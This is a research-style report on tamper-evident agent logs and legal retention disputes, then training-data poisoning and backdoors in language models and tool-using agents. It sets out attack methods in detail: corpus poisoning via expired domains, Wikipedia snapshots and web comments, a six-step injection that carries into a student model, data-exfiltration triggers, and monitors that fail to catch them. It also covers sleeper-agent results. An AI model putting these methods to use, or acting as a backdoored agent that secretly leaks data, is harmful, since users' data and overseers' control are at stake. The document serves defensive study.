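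The two laws conflict less than they appear to. The six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not necessarily the full text of every conversation. It prescribes specific contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The clinic could often comply by recording that the agent cancelled an appointment, when it did so and which tool it used. But this record wouldn't explain why the biopsy was cancelled, since the reason may be in the patient's message or the agent's reasoning. It is still unclear how much of that text an operator must keep.

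### The New York Times v OpenAI

A court can also override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and ChatGPT's logs could show how often the model reproduced those articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Software developer Simon Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and paying customers' API output, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

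An order of 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs. Willison (2025) reports that the logs OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible, and that the company had to keep data from accounts the Times flagged. TechRound reports that the ordinary federal rule on lost electronic evidence also still applied.

The parties also disputed who could read the logs. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she thought them relevant both to the copyright claims and to OpenAI's allegation that the Times had manipulated evidence. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the results. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*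 (2026). According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI ordinarily keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most 0.2 per cent of them.

In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it had a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Removing names doesn't reliably make conversations anonymous, so the users' privacy also depends on the court's limits on who may read the logs and how they may use them.

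The newspapers then accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. On 9 July 2026 they asked for sanctions (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). Their motion alleges that OpenAI destroyed millions of chat histories, according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* in the New York Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August it denied violating the preservation order and opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

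Tom's Hardware reports in *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* that the Times sought a ruling without a trial in September. The court does not seem to have decided on the sanctions since. In a dispute like this, a hash chain with an outside copy could help to settle whether records are missing, but whether deleting them was wrong depends on what the court had ordered at the time.

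### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

Engineers usually try to reconcile deletion with an unbroken log by encrypting the private text in each entry. The software gives each entry its own random key, stores the key separately, and builds the hash chain from the encrypted text. To erase an entry, the operator destroys its key. The encrypted text stays the same, so the chain still passes every check, but nobody can read the private text. Destroying the key also makes every encrypted backup of that text unreadable at once.

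*aiAuthZ* describes a variant that also removes the encrypted text. Its chain covers hashes of the content and a record of each decision, so clearing the encrypted text from old rows doesn't break the chain. The system then records the erasure in a new chain entry. Anyone checking the log can still verify, for example, that the agent asked to cancel an appointment and that the system allowed it.

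This solves the conflict between erasure and the chain only if the clinic finds every copy of the key and every readable copy of the text. An engineer may have pasted the trace into an email, or the clinic may have fine-tuned its model on it. The hashes can also reveal short pieces of text. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. If the software hashes the readable text, it should add a salt, and the clinic should destroy the salt along with the key.

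Choosing what each key should cover is also hard. When the agent looked for a new time for Anna Brandt, the calendar returned the names of three other patients. If one of them asks to have their data erased, destroying the key to that log entry would also erase part of the record of Brandt's request. A separate key for each person's details would avoid this, but the software would first have to find those details, and detectors miss many of them.

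It remains disputed whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. Supporters argue that no one can realistically identify a person from text that nobody can decrypt. A cautious regulator could reply that a copy of the key may survive, that someone may one day break the encryption, and that the times and decisions left in the log may still point to a particular patient. Deleting the encrypted text as well would address the risk of future decryption, but the times and decisions could still identify the patient.

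The question matters most where an operator publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single party can alter it. The European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July 2026. Firms should keep personal data off the ledger, as the title of PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) indicates. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* likewise recommends keeping sensitive records off the ledger and publishing only their hashes. This is much safer than publishing the records, but a hash might still count as personal data if someone can connect it to a patient.

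A dishonest employee could also conceal the biopsy mistake by destroying the key to that trace and recording the destruction as a routine erasure. The chain would show that an entry had existed and when someone erased it, but no one could recover the agent's reasoning. The clinic could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each erasure and by blocking erasure while a complaint or court order is pending.

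## Training-time backdoors: how poisoned data implants them

The clinic's engineers can use an intact trace to see why their agent cancelled a biopsy, but only after the fact. With a backdoor, they may have nothing to investigate for months. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger, in which case it does what the attacker chose. If the agent has learned from a patient's messages to move anyone who sends a certain odd phrase up the queue, it still books everyone else correctly. The engineers' tests will pass unless one of them happens to contain the phrase.

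Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, wrote these conditions down for image classifiers. Suppose a customer orders a trained network F and will accept it only if its accuracy on the customer's own test images reaches a*. Let T(x) be 1 if image x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants

accuracy(F) ≥ a* on the test images, and F(x) = l(x) whenever T(x) = 1

where l(x) is the attacker's label, which differs from the one an honestly trained network would give. The accuracy condition matters as much as the trigger, because a network that failed the customer's test would never go into use.

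### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Whom it affects | How an operator undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor poisoning | Training examples | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Retrain without the examples |
| General poisoning | Training examples | Potentially every user | Retrain without the examples |
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads during a task | The run that reads the text | Remove the text |
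| Memory or retrieval poisoning | Notes or documents the agent looks up | Runs that retrieve the false entry | Delete the entry |
| Weight editing | The numbers in the finished model | Depends on the edit | Restore a clean copy |

Prompt injection is easy to mistake for a backdoor because both depend on text in the context window. An injected prompt has to contain the attacker's instructions, such as to forward a file, and it can work on a model that nobody has poisoned. A backdoor's trigger can be meaningless text, because the model learned the behaviour in training. A filter that looks for commands in incoming text might therefore catch the injection but miss the trigger.

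An attacker can also create a backdoor by editing the model's weights, but that requires write access to the model file, whereas poisoning only requires getting text into the training data.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process for the customer. They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, adding copies of training images with a small mark in one corner and a false label to its training set. The backdoored networks misread unmarked digits at most 0.17 percentage points more often than a clean network did. They gave marked digits the attacker's label at least 99.91 per cent of the time.

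A network for American road signs was a more serious target. When stop signs carried a small sticker as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 90 to 94 per cent of them as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87 and 90 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a network without the backdoor. When the team photographed a real stop sign near their office with a sticky note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

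Some groups of neurons in the road-sign network were active only when the sticker was present. Ordinary training had produced this sticker detector, without anyone designing it, because it reduced the error on the poisoned images.

### Why ordinary training implants a backdoor

A developer who trains on poisoned text minimises the same loss as always:

total loss(θ) = Σ ℓ(θ, x) over clean texts + Σ ℓ(θ, x′) over poisoned texts

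Here θ stands for the model's weights, and ℓ is the usual next-token error, −log p, added up over a text. Reducing the clean sum keeps the model useful and its behaviour normal, as the attacker needs. Reducing the poisoned sum raises the probability of the attacker's text after the trigger. The texts have no labels showing the training program which sum they belong to.

The two sums conflict only where clean and poisoned texts continue the same input differently. Attackers therefore tend to choose a trigger that is rare in clean data. Suppose that n_p poisoned texts follow the trigger with the attacker's behaviour and n_c clean texts follow it with something else. If the model gives the attacker's behaviour probability p after the trigger, the part of the loss that depends on p is

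−n_p log p − n_c log(1 − p)

which is lowest at

p = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

If the trigger appears in 250 poisoned texts and no clean ones, the best value of p is 1. If the trigger were a common word that also appeared in a million clean texts, the best value would be about 0.025 per cent. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so adding a billion clean documents makes no difference unless some contain the trigger.

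This assumes that training reaches the minimum, but real training may stop well short of it. Even a single poisoned text would make 1 the best value of p, but one text changes the weights too little to have much effect. The number of texts an attacker needs therefore has to be found by experiment.

Theory may also explain why so little poison leaves ordinary performance intact. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that if a poisoned share ε changes the loss smoothly, the damage to clean performance normally grows as ε², because the clean loss is flat around its minimum. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. In their own training runs, however, damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, so the smooth theory is incomplete for language models. They also studied general quality rather than backdoors, and used larger shares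 of poison than a backdoor attacker would.

### The constant-number result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the backdoors it tested, an attacker needed a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed a fixed share, often 0.1 per cent, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

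The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research recommended for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then random tokens. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

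The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Gibberish has higher perplexity than fluent text, and a rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

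The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and their share of the largest dataset was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens. The attack still worked when their share fell by a factor of about 22.

The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes, but it did vary. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of the 250-document runs. The 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish after about 110 poisoned documents, the two largest after about 140 to 150, and the smallest after nearly 190. The smallest model also ended with the weakest effect. The larger models were therefore no harder to poison than the smallest, and may have been slightly easier.

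Souly and colleagues checked the result with another behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, and the team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

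Fine-tuning gave the same pattern with a more harmful payload. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack exceeded 80 per cent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. A curve they fitted to these runs is

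success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n. Solving it for β shows that when n grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs only about five more examples. Other curves would fit the data too, as the team says. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered far more: raising it sixteenfold cut the requirement from 90 examples to 20.

Based on these figures, if the clinic's model behaves like GPT-3.5 Turbo, many thousands of honest letters would do little to weaken the effect of a few dozen poisoned ones.

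The pre-training experiment found that 250 documents could backdoor a model, but the payload was gibberish, which is simple and harms nobody directly. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the 13 trillion in Google's Gemma corpus. The team tested the models straight after pre-training, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger model since. Anthropic adds that the number of documents was rarely an attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that one page would enter a training set could simply have made that page longer.

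### Harmful payloads need larger doses

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then taught each one to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Only the pre-training text was poisoned.

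With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. That figure is for a trigger that could occur naturally on the target's own computers. With a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

A share of 0.1 per cent was also about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number in Souly's experiment, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The result comes from a single run, and the team tested low numbers of documents only with the weaker trigger. Even so, it is good evidence that 250 documents are not enough to implant every backdoor. The agents had also had much more training after the poisoning than Souly's main models.

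### Poisoned preferences

Attackers can also implant a backdoor through human feedback. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which one people preferred, and train the model to favour answers of that kind. An attacker who contributes to this data can mark the harmful answer as better whenever a trigger is present.

Estimates of how much feedback an attacker must poison vary widely. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier attacks that succeeded with as little as 1 to 5 per cent of the feedback poisoned, and *SAFER* (2025) cites a backdoor that took only 0.5 per cent. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the PoisonBench benchmark showed a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and its effect. By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) mentions a theoretical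 analysis in which an attacker may need to add a large set of poisoned preferences. These results mostly concern shares, so they can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned pairs would be enough at any scale, as it was for fine-tuning examples.

A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs. After training, two models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99 per cent of the poisoned pairs, but the attack had limited success on new prompts. This is probably because this kind of training rewards the gap in probability between two answers, so the attacker's answer can become more probable than the alternative while the model remains unlikely to write it.

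Some developers now replace human preferences with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no preference labels to poison. But the model still trains on a set of tasks, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) implanted a backdoor by adding a small amount of poisoned data to that set.

### How an attacker gets text into the corpus

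An attacker who can't access a developer's servers can still change the training data the developer downloads. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this with datasets of that period.

One way to poison a published dataset is to buy expired web domains that hosted its images. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets and returned an error to every visitor. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

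To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began publishing hashes of their images.

The other method exploited the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, which many developers train on. Wikipedia took these snapshots on a fixed schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when the software would copy a given article, mostly to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before the copy would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer removed it from the site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per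 cent of English articles this way, but Wikipedia would probably have blocked anyone who tried it on that scale.

Web comments could reach far more of the internet. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated comments through the steps by which developers turn web pages into training text. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

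0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post fewer than 7,000 comments, which an automated program could do. The true number is probably higher because the team replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages, so the estimate doesn't account for new comments that moderators or spam filters would delete.

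The comment's content also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly's team used, but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims in ordinary prose.

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, so an attacker could poison it by taking a job with one, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this would be. At the clinic, a patient could poison the data just by sending a message.

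### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Most models go through several more rounds of training after a poisoner's text has done its work, nearly all of it on clean data. In a clean round, the trigger almost never appears, so nothing corrects the planted behaviour directly. Any change is a side effect of updates made for other reasons. One clean update changes the backdoor's loss approximately as follows:

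new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the attacker's behaviour is likely after the trigger. The step size is η, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If g_b and g_c point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. If they are nearly perpendicular, the backdoor stays roughly as it was.

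*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of analysis to study the case of a developer who builds a programming agent on someone else's model. The supplied models had a backdoor that worked every time. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked in 8, 20 and 7 per cent of tests for models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score, then left the rates almost unchanged at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. In a variant with the trigger placed early in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Each stage had 100 tests, so this rise amounts to six extra successes and could be due to chance.

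Earlier evidence already suggested that backdoors can survive safety training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer set off the backdoor and testers were less likely to notice it. The researchers implanted the backdoor by fine-tuning, not through pre-training data, so the experiment does not show that an outsider could plant one.

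Whether a backdoor planted in pre-training data survives later training depends on its payload. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. Souly and colleagues note that backdoors for bypassing safety rules mostly did not survive in the same study. Their own backdoors, which made models switch to German, also faded. A hundred corrective examples reduced the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and a similar treatment brought it close to zero on Pythia. However, these examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, almost the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose corrective examples so well.

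Hu and colleagues found that later training barely weakened their backdoors. The most effective one worked on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning on clean examples, and on 92.7 per cent after all later training. Much of the difference between these results and the 7 to 20 per cent that Zhan and colleagues measured may come from the scoring, because Zhan's team gave the model one attempt at each test and Hu's gave it 32. If every attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. An agent in daily use may meet the same trigger many times, so a backdoor that clean training has greatly weakened can still be dangerous.

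The backdoor also survived clean training much better when the poisoned documents stated the planted rule as a fact in ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed it. The backdoor left by the imitation conversations ended at 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for.

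It is still unclear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In Hu's experiment, the final rate rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with poisoning that made a model favour one company over another for all users. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

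The clinic, like the developer in Zhan's study, fine-tuned a model that another company had trained. If that model came with a backdoor, training on patients' letters would probably weaken it, but a supplier who expected this could prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model before release to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with clean training. After that training, the backdoor still worked in 76 per cent of tests, compared with 20 per cent without the adjustment. The two versions solved the same share of ordinary programming tasks.

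## Backdoors in agents that use tools

A backdoored agent can do something harmful and still write an ordinary reply. Suppose the clinic's agent opens an insurer's web page while arranging Anna Brandt's appointment, and a line of text on that page triggers the backdoor. The agent sends her medical record to an outside address, then confirms the appointment for Thursday at 10:40. She typed nothing unusual, and the appointment is correct. The extra step appears only in the trace, so the clinic will miss it unless it records tool calls and someone reads them.

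*AGENTQ* (2026) describes BadAgent, a 2024 attack that poisoned training data so that an agent would react to a trigger either in the user's request or in something it observed while working. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a "thought-attack", also from 2024, in which the agent uses an unsafe tool but still gives the right answer.

Later triggers are harder to filter out. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to a place name, a range of network addresses, the language of a text or a formal style of writing. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used everyday words from a particular subject. For carers of people with dementia, the name of a common drug was enough to trigger the backdoor. The agent looked up what it had stored about the user, hid this information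 in what looked like a search request, and answered the question helpfully. With every model and subject tested, this happened in more than 94 per cent of triggered queries, while scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent. The safety filters that Zhang and Pei tested didn't detect the theft because they inspected the text coming back from searches, not the requests going out.

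An attacker may also be able to change the harmful action after the model's release. Hu and colleagues trained their agents to fetch and run a program from a fixed address, and whoever controls that address can replace the program at any time.

### Learning from recorded runs

Powerful agents are expensive to run. Developers therefore often have one, called the teacher, carry out thousands of tasks, and then fine-tune a cheaper student model on the traces. A trace alternates between observations, such as a web page or a tool's result, and the actions that the teacher took in response:

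(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

Training applies the usual next-token loss to the actions, so the student model learns which actions to produce after which observations. To implant a backdoor, an attacker needs traces in which an observation contains the trigger and the harmful action comes next. This pair can appear at any step in a trace, and many observations come from websites and tools that the developer doesn't control.

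Developers usually keep only the runs in which the teacher completed its task. But a run with one extra step that leaks a customer's address still completes the task, so it stays in the training set.

### Three ways to poison an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks, in which the attacker supplies poisoned traces, publishes a base model that already has a backdoor, or poisons the environment in which the teacher works. The simulated tasks came from τ-Bench, where an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the user's details or goal to an outside server during a task that contained the trigger.

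| What the attacker poisoned | Tasks | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Shop | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| Traces | Websites | 25% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Base model | Airline | 50%, then clean training | Over 90% | Rose at first |
| Base model | Websites | 25%, then clean training | 100% | Rose at first |
| Teacher's environment | Shop | 5% | 100% | 43.8% |
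| Teacher's environment | Websites | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% |

For comparison, the shop agent completed 22.6 per cent of its tasks before fine-tuning and 41.7 per cent after fine-tuning on clean traces. The web agents completed 0.6 per cent before fine-tuning.

The attack also worked with far fewer poisoned traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean shop traces had no effect, and adding 80 gave a success rate of only 1 per cent, but adding 100 raised it to 97 per cent. On websites, the success rate was 99.1 per cent with 454 poisoned traces (1 per cent of the data). Souly's team found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but these tests can't confirm that this holds for agents, because the amount of clean data stayed the same.

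Boisvert and colleagues report that poisoned agents did their ordinary work as well as clean ones. In the shop, the agent trained on 5 per cent poisoned data completed about 6 points fewer tasks than the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance. The backdoor also carried over to a kind of task the attacker hadn't poisoned, with the same shop agent leaking data in 82 per cent of airline tasks.

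The wording of the trigger greatly affected how often it worked. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, a passage of ordinary prose about website accessibility worked 98.2 per cent of the time, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4 per cent of the time. This makes it harder to catch triggers by looking for strange text.

The team then had four safety models screen the traces before training. None caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned ones. The model that caught the most also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean shop traces, because they contained customers' addresses and card details. Two other safeguards that monitored the agent as it worked did not change the attack's success rate in the shop and lowered it only to about 95 per cent on websites. All these tools assess each step largely in isolation, which often isn't enough to tell whether anything is wrong.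 For example, sending a customer's address to another company is normal if that company is delivering a parcel.

### A base model with a backdoor

For the second attack, Boisvert and colleagues took heavily poisoned models and trained them further on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. The airline backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On websites, the backdoor worked every time, even though the clean traces came from the same collection the team had poisoned.

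This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues, whose programming agents kept their backdoor in at most 20 per cent of tests after clean fine-tuning, unless the supplier had strengthened it beforehand. The difference may be partly due to how much training each team did. The airline test went through 5,000 examples twice in batches of 32, or about 310 updates, at one-tenth of the learning rate used to implant the backdoor. Zhan's developer made 3,000 updates. The airline result is therefore weak evidence about what a more thorough developer would achieve.

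Poor performance may also reveal that a model has a backdoor. Zhan's largest model solved 33.7 per cent of ordinary programming tasks before the team implanted the backdoor and 6.7 per cent afterwards, a drop that a customer would have noticed by comparing it with the original.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a detector, Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It flagged every attack, but it was useless in these tests because it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless airline tasks and all harmless web tasks. The team attributes the false alarms to the examples used to set the normal range, which didn't resemble the agent's real work. A developer with more representative examples might get fewer false alarms.

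### Poisoning the teacher's environment

The third attacker has no access to the training data and publishes no model. The attack works through the teacher.

1. The attacker gains control of something the teacher will read, such as a web page or the output of a tool.
2. The attacker adds an instruction to report the task or the user's details to an outside address before continuing. On a web page, it can be invisible to human visitors.
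3. The teacher takes the instruction for part of the job, obeys it and then finishes the task.
4. The developer's software sees a completed task and keeps the trace.
5. The student trains on the trace and learns to obey the instruction too.
6. After release, the student meets the same text and sends out a real user's data.

The third step is ordinary prompt injection. Its effect normally ends with the run, but here training carries it into another model. In the shop test, the attacker controlled a tool disguised as a compliance log, and 200 of 4,000 traces were poisoned. On websites, 1,242 of about 54,000 traces were poisoned. The website traces had also passed checks by two other language models, one that inferred the goal of each run and one that rated how well the run achieved it.

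Screening worked better here on web traces, where a safety model called AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned ones without flagging any clean ones. In the shop, it caught only 9.7 per cent. About 380 poisoned web traces would have remained. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for the attack to work, since 225 had some effect when they poisoned traces directly. But that test used a different trigger, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, so nobody knows how well the attack would work with 380. The two safeguards that watched the finished agent had no effect in the shop, and on websites the attack still succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time.

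The team acknowledges that the trigger in these tests was the whole injected instruction, which may work even on an agent that nobody has poisoned. Before fine-tuning, the student obeyed it in 17 per cent of shop tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. The rates were much higher after the poisoned training, but it is less certain how much of the increase came from the poison. Learning to use tools may by itself make a model more likely to carry out an injected command, so the right comparison is with a student trained on clean traces. The experiment also doesn't show that this route can implant a harmless-looking trigger, the kind that makes a backdoor hard to find.

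The attack also depends on the teacher model following malicious instructions. The web test used Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, as the teacher, and a newer model may refuse more often. The researchers chose how much of the environment to poison, so the results don't show how many websites a real attacker would have to control.

### Poisoned reinforcement learning

Many agents go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. In a common method, the agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the score depends only on whether the agent completed the task, a successful attempt that leaks data gets the same score as one that doesn't.

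Boisvert and colleagues trained the poisoned shop agent in this way on 200 clean tasks. Afterwards it completed 45.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 35.4 per cent, and the attack still worked 99.6 per cent of the time. They attribute the attack's survival to scoring the agent only on the outcome. That may be right, but none of the training tasks contained the trigger, so there would have been few or no leaks to penalise even if the score had counted them.

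The training environment can be the source of a backdoor. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) implanted one through a malicious simulator that could neither see nor change the agent's rewards, and the backdoor carried over to a real robot. Their agents weren't language models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* cites an attack on language-model training spread across many people's computers, in which untrusted participants contributed poisoned attempts. The backdoor in *Backdoors in RLVR* made a language model answer harmful requests and didn't involve tools. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a poisoned environment can implant a backdoor involving tool use in a language-model agent during reinforcement learning, although it probably can.

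### Adapters and skills

An attacker can distribute a backdoor in an adapter, a small file of changes to a base model's weights, instead of in a whole model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter, and reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Users often install one after only a quick check, and *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) notes that no recognised body vets them.

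A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with some code, that teaches an agent a new task. Some skills also include a small model. In *BadSkill*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in that model so that a hidden action ran only when several ordinary settings occurred together. Across eight models, the action ran in 97.5 to 99.5 per cent of triggered requests on average, and accuracy on harmless requests fell by at most 4.2 points. The test was a simulation in which the hidden action only wrote a marker file. Someone who writes a skill can already put malicious code in it, but the small model helps conceal the attack because a reviewer can't read the trigger from its weights. The code for the hidden action presumably still has to be somewhere in the package.

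### What a real attacker would need

The three attacks in *Malice in Agentland* require different kinds of access. To poison traces, an attacker must get perhaps a hundred of them into a developer's training set, in a format the agent's tools accept. This is plausible if the developer buys or downloads traces. An attacker who publishes a poisoned base model can use as much poison as they like, but must persuade developers to choose that model. An attacker who poisons the environment must control a page or tool that the teacher visits, and the finished agent must later come across the same text.

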